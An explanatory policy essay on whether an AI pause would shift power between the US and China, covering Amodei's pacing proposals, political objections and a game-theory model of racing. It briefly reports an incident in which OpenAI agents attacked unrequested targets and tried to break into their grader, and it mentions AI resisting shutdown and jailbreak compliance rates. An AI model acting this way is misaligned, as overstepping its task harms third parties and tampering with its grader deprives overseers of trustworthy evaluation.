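# Would an AI pause shift the balance between the United States, China and Europe?

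## The proposals to slow AI and the objection that a rival would win

An AI pause is a halt to the training of AI models more capable than existing ones, for a set time or until some condition is met. Researchers and campaigners have called for one since 2023. In September 2026 the heads of several large American AI companies backed a milder measure, a coordinated slowdown, but President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day, mainly because of China. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, China may take the lead in a technology that could decide which state is stronger.

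The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known American ones. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Pretraining is the first stage of training. Compute means the computing power needed to train a model and to run it afterwards.

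Much of the recent alarm comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress accelerates. A limited form already exists, since AI models write much of the code at the companies that build them. In the full form, which no present model can achieve, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Supporters of a slowdown argue that people could lose track of what they are building, while opponents argue that whoever comes second may never catch up.

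### Pause, pacing and release delay

Newspapers and politicians often use "pause" for measures that differ a good deal in what they stop.

A pause in the strict sense stops the training of more capable models. Companies could still sell, run and study the models they already have.

Pacing means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed without stopping it. A company might wait some weeks after finishing a model before using it to build the next one, or wait until its safety tests are complete. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who did most to popularize the word, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

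With a release delay, the developer finishes the model but holds it back from the public for longer, usually for testing, while research inside the company can continue at full speed. The newsletter essay *America First* makes the hopeful argument that American companies might keep their lead this way while delaying what the rest of the world can see and copy. Its author admits that this is speculation without much evidence. A release delay does little about recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without being released.

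Anthropic adopted a little of each in November 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse. It also now bars the use of any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans. The hold on releases came late in the month. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control") notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a few weeks earlier.

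Any of these measures can be unilateral, where one state or its companies slow down while rivals continue, or joint, where rival states agree to slow down and do so together. An agreement among American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be unilateral if no Chinese company took part. The company heads used the word "coordinated" in September, which could describe either kind.

### From the 2023 letter to the September essay

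In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Elon Musk was among those who signed, but the leading companies did not pause.

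In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the idea made little sense to him at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so there was little in them to study. He compares studying them to doing human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026 if they had the time.

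Pressure from inside the industry had grown by then. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted the phrase. By mid-September, more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement endorsing a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). That same week, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, publicly warning of world-ending consequences if the technology grew out of control.

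In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI, he writes, has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, without a calculation to support it.

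His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that somebody independent can check what it does. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law.
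3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes the third step as four rising levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei hopes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

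Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all declared their support the same day. Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Still, the declarations required little of most of them, because they had endorsed a slowdown that others would join and could keep going while nobody organised one. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds that the companies let evaluators in but do not give them the full access an employee has.

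### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and is addressed mainly to Congress. He calls it an early outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams (2026), in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, set out what the five principles would require:

- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or starts using it internally;
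- independent safety testing, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- independent evaluators inside each company;
- a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a powerful new model to develop still more advanced ones;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

The waiting period is the most novel of these proposals. Amodei likens it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the loop of AI building AI from accelerating out of control, and give people time to examine each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a much shorter version.

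The safety thresholds come closer to a pause than Amodei's language suggests. A company that could not meet its threshold would have to stop advancing until it did, which is a pause in one ordinary sense of the word. How often this would happen depends on how demanding the thresholds are.

Amodei himself still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals, so Zvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A joint pause would remove the fear of authoritarian states but leave the other two reasons in place. According to the Indian newspaper, the furthest of Amodei's own proposed steps in September was a full pause with China.

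### The objection

People can oppose a slowdown without believing that AI is harmless. Their argument can start from Amodei's premise that AI systems may soon be extraordinarily powerful, and it goes roughly as follows.

A state with much better AI than its rivals could gain a large military and economic advantage over them. China has the means and the motive to pursue that advantage, and will not stop because American companies have decided to be careful. The American lead is short, rarely more than six to 12 months by Amodei's estimate, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of the November essay. A long American pause would therefore let China take the lead. It would not make Americans safer, since a dangerous system built in China would endanger them too. The United States would lose its influence over how the technology develops, and the world would face the same risk a few months later.

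Amodei accepts much of this objection. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, as NDTV reported in *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. On his premises, democracies acting alone can slow down by no more than their lead. If China's speed stays the same, a full stop uses up a nine-month lead in nine months, and work at half speed uses it up in eighteen.

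A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown, which explains why his plan combines measures that critics find contradictory. He asks American companies to slow down, but he also wants tighter export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad) and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The New Indian Express article sees an unresolved tension in asking for a slowdown and a wider lead at once. The two goals are compatible on timing but hard to reconcile diplomatically, and China's state-backed *Global Times* promptly called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

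The objection depends mainly on two premises, that Chinese developers would keep their speed if the Americans slowed and that a lead of some months matters a great deal. Neither is obvious, but American politicians have mostly taken both for granted.

### What American leaders have said

Trump answered on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) add in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify. The next day he called the alarm "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

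Here Trump conflates the claim that the dangers are imaginary with the claim that America must stay ahead whatever the dangers. Someone who takes the risks seriously can still accept the second claim, so evidence about rogue agents will not settle whether America should slow AI development.

On CNN the same Sunday, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued against a legal halt. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said in the interview, which TheWrap covered in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He added that if the companies at the frontier wanted to slow down by themselves, "that's fine". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) also reports that he warned against an "emergency moratorium". David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI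 policy, made a similar argument. He wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should act responsibly, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Johnson and Sacks accept a voluntary slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of China. If a slowdown lets China catch up, it does so whether Congress orders it or companies choose it. This suggests that part of their objection is to government compulsion. They could reply that a company can drop a voluntary slowdown as soon as a Chinese competitor gets close, while a law takes longer to undo. That is a fair point about how to design a law, but a weaker argument against slowing down at all.

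The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". On 10 November, before travelling to China for a summit, he said that the two countries would compete but also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives his remarks at length. After the summit he told CNBC that America's best defence was to keep its laboratories at the frontier. He also said that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That cannot be right as stated, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

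Politicians in both parties fear falling behind China. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, as saying that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". It also quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by out-innovating it rather than by burdening developers with European-style rules. Lobbyists have used the same argument to support a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. "Moratorium" here meant a stop to the rules, the reverse of what Johnson was warning against.

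Many of the laws that face this objection would not slow AI companies much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at the best-known safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One of the bills' main requirements is that the biggest companies disclose which behaviours they have told their models to avoid. This is much less restrictive than halting a training run, so an argument against a halt does not necessarily apply to it.

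Congress has moved slowly. In September, some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Amodei's November proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but Trump will still have his veto.

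### Critics who distrust the companies, and critics who want a full stop

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pacing plan does not concern China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he should not set the pace. When the September essay came out, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. The share sale went ahead in November, shortly before the second essay.

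Karpf's practical complaint is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that heavy fines back them up. He argues that evaluators who are invited in by a company and earn a fraction of what its engineers earn will end up applying for jobs there. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Karpf wants stricter government enforcement, so his argument addresses who should control the pace of AI development but leaves open how much it should slow.

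Sacks also suspects the companies, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks they are attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders obtain rules that hold back newer competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has thought hard about how to control AI but hasn't considered how to control the officials who could switch it off.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose a slowdown. Rules that bind everyone would suit a company already in front, but a delay that binds only Anthropic would put it at a disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He has shares to sell, but that does not make the risks he describes any smaller.

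Others think he asks for far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote on the evening the November essay came out. Common Dreams also reports that some safety experts say the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

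Supporters of a ban in one country need to answer the objection that China would win. Zvi, who finds the plan too weak, offers a partial answer. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, mainly because China might not push the frontier much further after reaching it. He believes the United States could manage the competition with China if that were the only worry.

### Three meanings of "balance"

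The objection depends on a shared understanding of what it means to be ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, when energy, manufacturing, engineers and alliances also matter.

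One way to judge who is ahead is to compare each side's best models. Trump and Amodei usually mean this kind of lead, and it is the easiest to report because anyone can give two models the same test and compare the scores. The capability gap is the number of months between the leader's models reaching a measured level and the follower's models matching it.

Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models and argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Anthropic has a stake in emphasizing compute because it competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips. But it is still useful to distinguish compute from model quality, because a country can have good models today and too few chips to make the next ones or run them widely.

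The balance can also depend on who puts AI to use in factories, offices, laboratories and armed forces. McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that deploying AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an essay from July 2025, similarly predicts that once capable models are easy to get, the advantage will go to whoever uses the technology most effectively.

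A slowdown might not affect model performance, computing capacity and the use of AI in the same way. If American companies stopped training for six months, Chinese models might draw closer to American ones on tests, but the United States would still have the chips already installed in its data centres. A hospital in Ohio or a carmaker in Bavaria could spend those six months learning to use the models it already had.

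## What a lead in AI is worth to a state

A better AI model does little for a state if a rival matches it seven months later and nothing important has happened in between. The objection to a slowdown therefore assumes that a state can turn a short lead into military or economic strength before its rival catches up. At the extreme, the lead becomes a decisive advantage, large enough for the state to impose its will on all rivals.

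Much of the writing on this question is about a possible lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. There is no agreed test for it. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman says that no memo will announce its arrival, and that one could argue a form of it exists already. Under any definition, a state that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and may fail to, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out.

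### Cyber operations, military planning and autonomous weapons

A state can turn a better model into power most directly through cyber operations, because the weapon and the target are both software. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent. Mitre works at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government. He described a possible "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so complete that the victim could not respond with a cyberattack of its own. Even this would not give the attacker a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, which could still respond with missiles.

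In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security flaws in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from that May, argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. The episode is about the best evidence there is that a few months can matter, because whoever has such a model first can repair its own software, or break into other people's before they repair theirs.

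It is less clear how long such an edge lasts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that AI will favour attackers and nine that it will favour defenders, while the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders later. A state is also unlikely to keep a cyber capability to itself for long if novices can quickly acquire something similar. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive techniques much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, whereas participants in an earlier RAND study had gained no statistically significant benefit from AI help.

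A lead in AI takes longer to become useful in military planning. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in outlets linked to China's armed forces. Many of the writers want AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They hope it will combine information from different branches of the forces, coordinate groups of unmanned systems and get supplies to the front faster. They also complain of scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. A better general-purpose model might help with the algorithms, but it would not supply combat data or retrain the commanders. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not match what the armed forces actually do.

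Anthropic is much more confident about speed. It claims that once a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination, the government that controls the model can field that ability in weeks. That is plausible for software on drones that an army already owns, but implausible if the army has to build the drones first.

Once aircraft need no pilots, the number of aircraft may matter more than their quality. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and RAND colleagues, 2026) examines how AI would change contests such as quantity against quality and hiding against finding. It uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

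ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a battle between 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, and 950 cheap drones. Each side's strength is its lethality per aircraft multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the jets 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones 902,500 (950²). The drones win with about 300 left. The model is crude because it assumes that every aircraft can fire at any opponent until one side is gone. If it is even roughly right, a country with slightly worse AI and more factories could still win.

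The RAND team also doubts that better AI would let one side see everything. According to ScienceBlog, cheap decoys, fake radio traffic and well-timed movements could confuse even a superintelligent system, because it cannot analyse information it does not have. The team expects the armed forces that reorganise best to gain the advantage, even if others have better algorithms.

A state would come closest to a decisive advantage if it could disarm a nuclear rival. Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy because they are hard to find. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a world in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, and OpenAI has an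 interest in presenting its technology as momentous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, examines whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more actors.

### Automated labour and faster science

A company with an AI system that can do an engineer's job could run thousands of copies of it. Chips and electricity would then limit its output far more than hiring would. Research might speed up in the same way. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would extend to other technologies with military uses.

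Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, use this point to argue against the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. They write that if China got economically transformative AI first, its economy could pull further and further ahead of America's. They point to the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan had better forces at first but the larger Allied economies wore them down. America could build so many tanks and planes partly because it already had a large car industry.

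The advantage this argument describes takes years to build, and a seven-month lead leaves little time for it. If AI raised a country's annual growth from 3 to 10 percent and a rival got the same boost seven months later, the leader's economy would end up about 4 percent larger than it would have been without the head start. That is a lot of money, but it would not let one great power dominate another.

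To become decisive, the gain would have to reinforce itself. Early profits might pay for more chips, or early customers might become so dependent on the leader's systems that they never switch. Anthropic imagines a cycle in which a lead attracts allies, the allies enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger market extends the lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones. It allows that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that would make an early lead last.

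### How a small lead could grow

The strongest reason to care about a lead of a few months is recursive self-improvement. Suppose two developers progress at the same rate, with one seven months behind the other. The leader then automates its research and works ten times faster. Seven months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began, but the leader has since made 70 months' worth of progress at the old rate.

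If the follower now speeds up tenfold too, it stays seven months behind on the calendar, and the capability gap measures only that delay. But the difference between the leader's and the follower's models has grown from seven months of ordinary progress to 70 months, or almost six years.

The example leaves out much that would hold the leader back. Experiments would still take time and chips, discoveries might become harder to make, and the follower might copy some of them. If the leader had slowed down, the same arithmetic could also favor the follower. Anthropic's version of the argument starts from chips. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models do more of the next round of research. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute becomes a durable lead in AI, but it does not estimate how strong this feedback loop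 is. The loop could fade if each improvement took much more work than the one before.

### Decisive advantage from Bostrom to Anthropic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world, and called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". His answer depended on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the leading project would probably finish the transition before the next one started, since rivals are usually months or years apart. If it took decades, several projects could make the transition at the same time, and none would necessarily dominate. Bostrom worried at least as much about an AI system seizing power for itself as about a state using one to do so.

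Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to run an investment fund focused on AI, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, roughly the tenfold speed-up in the example above. With a lead of months, one country could then have vastly superhuman systems while the other had only human-level ones. He assumed that this would happen soon, that a state could quickly turn such systems into weapons, and that American laboratories could learn to keep their secrets, which he thought they were failing to do.

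Aschenbrenner's main comparison was the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces defeated Iraq's large army with few losses of their own. He put the technological gap there at a few decades. If progress were ten times faster than normal, a seven-month lead would be worth only about six years of progress at the normal pace. For the same lead to be worth twenty years, progress would have to be about 34 times faster, and weapons would have to be built as fast as they were conceived.

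In its paper, Anthropic wants democracies to have a longer lead, 12 to 24 months by 2028, but claims smaller benefits from it. In its favourable scenario, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation, so China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and Washington gains bargaining power and deters aggression. The scenario involves no conquest, and Anthropic rejects the idea that the contest has a finish line.

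In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China puts them to use faster at home, sells cheap AI abroad and gains power even though its models are slightly worse. Anthropic estimates that American models are only "several months" ahead today. So Anthropic, one of the most prominent advocates of a large lead, does not think the present one is decisive, and thinks the balance could shift towards China even if the United States keeps its lead.

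Anthropic's recommendations suit its business, including those that aren't about chips. Action against distillation would protect its models from copying, and government support for American AI exports would help it find customers. The advice may still be good, but Anthropic invented the two scenarios, and they do not show that its policies would produce the lead it wants.

Officials' beliefs about a decisive advantage can matter even if no such advantage exists. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,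 see serious danger in an all-out race driven by that expectation.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The history of earlier technologies gives less reason to value being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses across a whole economy. He finds that great powers rose by spreading these technologies widely and gained much less from inventing them. American companies pioneered fewer than a third of the key innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy. Germany was stronger in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried new production methods from one industry to the next.

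Mitre told the senators that military history supports this, because adopting a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. He cited work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

This does not mean China will win, because Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. His cases unfolded over decades, partly because companies had to retrain workers and rebuild factories. AI that could do much of that work might spread faster, and a state that used AI for a sudden cyberattack would not have to wait for the wider economy to adopt it.

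Chinese policy is nonetheless closer to Ding's account than to Bostrom's. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, argued that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI. They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He said that if everything came down to compute and AGI, "the United States would hold the decisive advantage", but that China is running several other races:

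- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers have fewer chips, so they build models that use only some of their parameters at a time, or store them less precisely. This makes the models cheaper to run.
- **Adoption.** Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. These have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
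- **Robotics.** The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are trying out such robots on their assembly lines.

China does not clearly lead in all of these areas. Downloads show what developers like to try, not how much useful work the models do, and Chan acknowledges that American companies earn far more from their models. He also ranks Waymo and Tesla first in self-driving cars and considers American robotics models the best, though he doubts that their makers can match China in mass production. Even so, a country could be seven months behind on the best model and ahead in some of these areas. Edelman says on the podcast that power comes from spreading AI through the economy. American companies have told him privately that they will use Chinese models for simple work because these cost about 5 percent as much.

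Bauschard, who asked how a small lead would become domination, gives an example of an advantage that would matter. He imagines China using AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. But this would require a specific gap between Chinese attack and American defence, which a test of general ability does not measure.

### A lead in systems that nobody controls

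All these routes to power depend on the AI doing what its owners want. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself on this point in his September essay, warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient tools of a government when he discusses China. A state that cannot control its most capable AI gains little from having it first, and may be the first to suffer an accident. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could change the balance between Washington and Beijing. Mitre warned of an AGI that resisted attempts to switch it off.

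The usual reply is that a careless rival may build such systems anyway. Amodei writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risks that AI will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's paper offers some evidence for this. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the American government tested models using a common trick for getting round their safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese military publications paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation.

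This evidence supports a narrower claim than Amodei's, because a model that helps a criminal is dangerous but is still doing what a person asked. The tests do not show whether Chinese systems are more likely to act against everyone's wishes, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were American.

Even if Amodei is right about Chinese carelessness, an American lead would not stop China from building a dangerous system seven months later. It would help only if Americans used those months to learn how to control such systems, strengthen their defences or persuade China to take more care. They would gain little safety if they spent the whole time racing to stay ahead. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that a larger lead would ease the pressure to skip safety tests. Frelinger and Mueller would rather invest in resilience and in ways to counter hostile AI, which would be useful whichever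 country reached AGI first.

### When seven months would be decisive

Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, so seven months is near the bottom of his range. For a lead of that size to be decisive, several things would have to be true together:

- AI research speeds up by a factor of tens during those months.
- The follower cannot copy or steal the results.
- The leader can field new weapons before the follower catches up.
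- Those weapons protect it from nuclear retaliation.
- It keeps control of its AI and is willing to use it against a rival.

If each of these five conditions had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. The true figure could be a good deal higher because they are not really independent. A huge speed-up in research, for example, would also make new weapons and defences more likely. But each condition is demanding. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not impose its will on the Soviet Union.

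A lead in AI would matter little if research continued at about its present speed, armies took years to absorb new systems, and most of the economic gain came from ordinary businesses using AI. A follower would then match the leader's model before the leader had done much with it.

A short lead can matter without being decisive. In cyber operations, seven months might be enough to steal secrets or plant hidden access that lasts for years. Prasad and Welch worry that Xi Jinping might attack Taiwan during a brief period of Chinese parity if he expected the United States to pull ahead again. That could happen even if the lead did not matter, as long as he believed it did.

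## When rivals can afford to stop: the game theory of racing

A state that is considering slowing down has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to do the same. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other in this way. Washington and Beijing can use it to work out what follows from a given belief about how dangerous AI is, but not to find out whether that belief is correct. The objection to a pause is right under some of these beliefs but not others.

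### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or pause without knowing the other's choice. A state that gets advanced AI alone receives a payoff of W, and the loser receives L. If both pause, each receives M. A catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control, leaves both with 0. Its probability is p if both states race and q if only one does. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

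The expected payoffs are then:

- M for each state if both pause;
- (1 − q)W for a state that races alone, and (1 − q)L for the one that paused;
- (1 − p)(W + L)/2 for each state if both race.

A state that breaks a joint pause gives up M and gets (1 − q)W instead. It therefore gains nothing by breaking the pause when M is at least (1 − q)W, which rearranges to q ≥ 1 − M/W.

Let W be 10, L be 2 and M be 6. Since 6 is the average of 10 and 2, each state values a joint pause as much as a race with even odds and no danger. The formula gives a threshold of 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. If a lone developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 40 percent, each state is tempted to break the pause. Above that, each prefers to keep the pause as long as the other does.

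The table gives one state's payoffs for three pairs of risks.

| | p = 0.2, q = 0.2 | p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | p = 0.9, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 4.8 | 3 | 0.6 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pausing is always best |

With both risks at 20 percent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival pauses (8 against 6) or races (4.8 against 1.6). So both race and get 4.8, although both would get 6 if they paused. A promise to pause does little to prevent this, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it trusted the other completely. With these numbers, an agreement needs a penalty that lowers the cheater's payoff by more than 2.

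At 50 percent the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each state now does best by matching its rival, which means pausing if the rival pauses (6 against 5) and still racing if the rival races (3 against 1). A joint pause needs no penalty, but each state must be fairly confident that the other will keep to it. If the rival pauses with probability t, pausing is worth 6t + 1(1 − t) and racing is worth 5t + 3(1 − t), so pausing is better when t is above two thirds. If both risks rise to 70 percent, that threshold drops to about 29 percent.

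The heads of two AI companies have described their position in much this way. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all competitors joined, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms. When the danger is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

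In the table's last column, a state should pause even if its rival races, because pausing yields 1 and racing yields 0.6. This is the only column where it makes sense to stop alone with no hope that the rival will follow. Pausing is better there because a second racer raises the risk from 50 to 90 percent, perhaps because each side skips tests to beat the other. This condition is demanding, since if the risk with one racer (q) is 50 percent, the risk with two (p) must be above about 83 percent.

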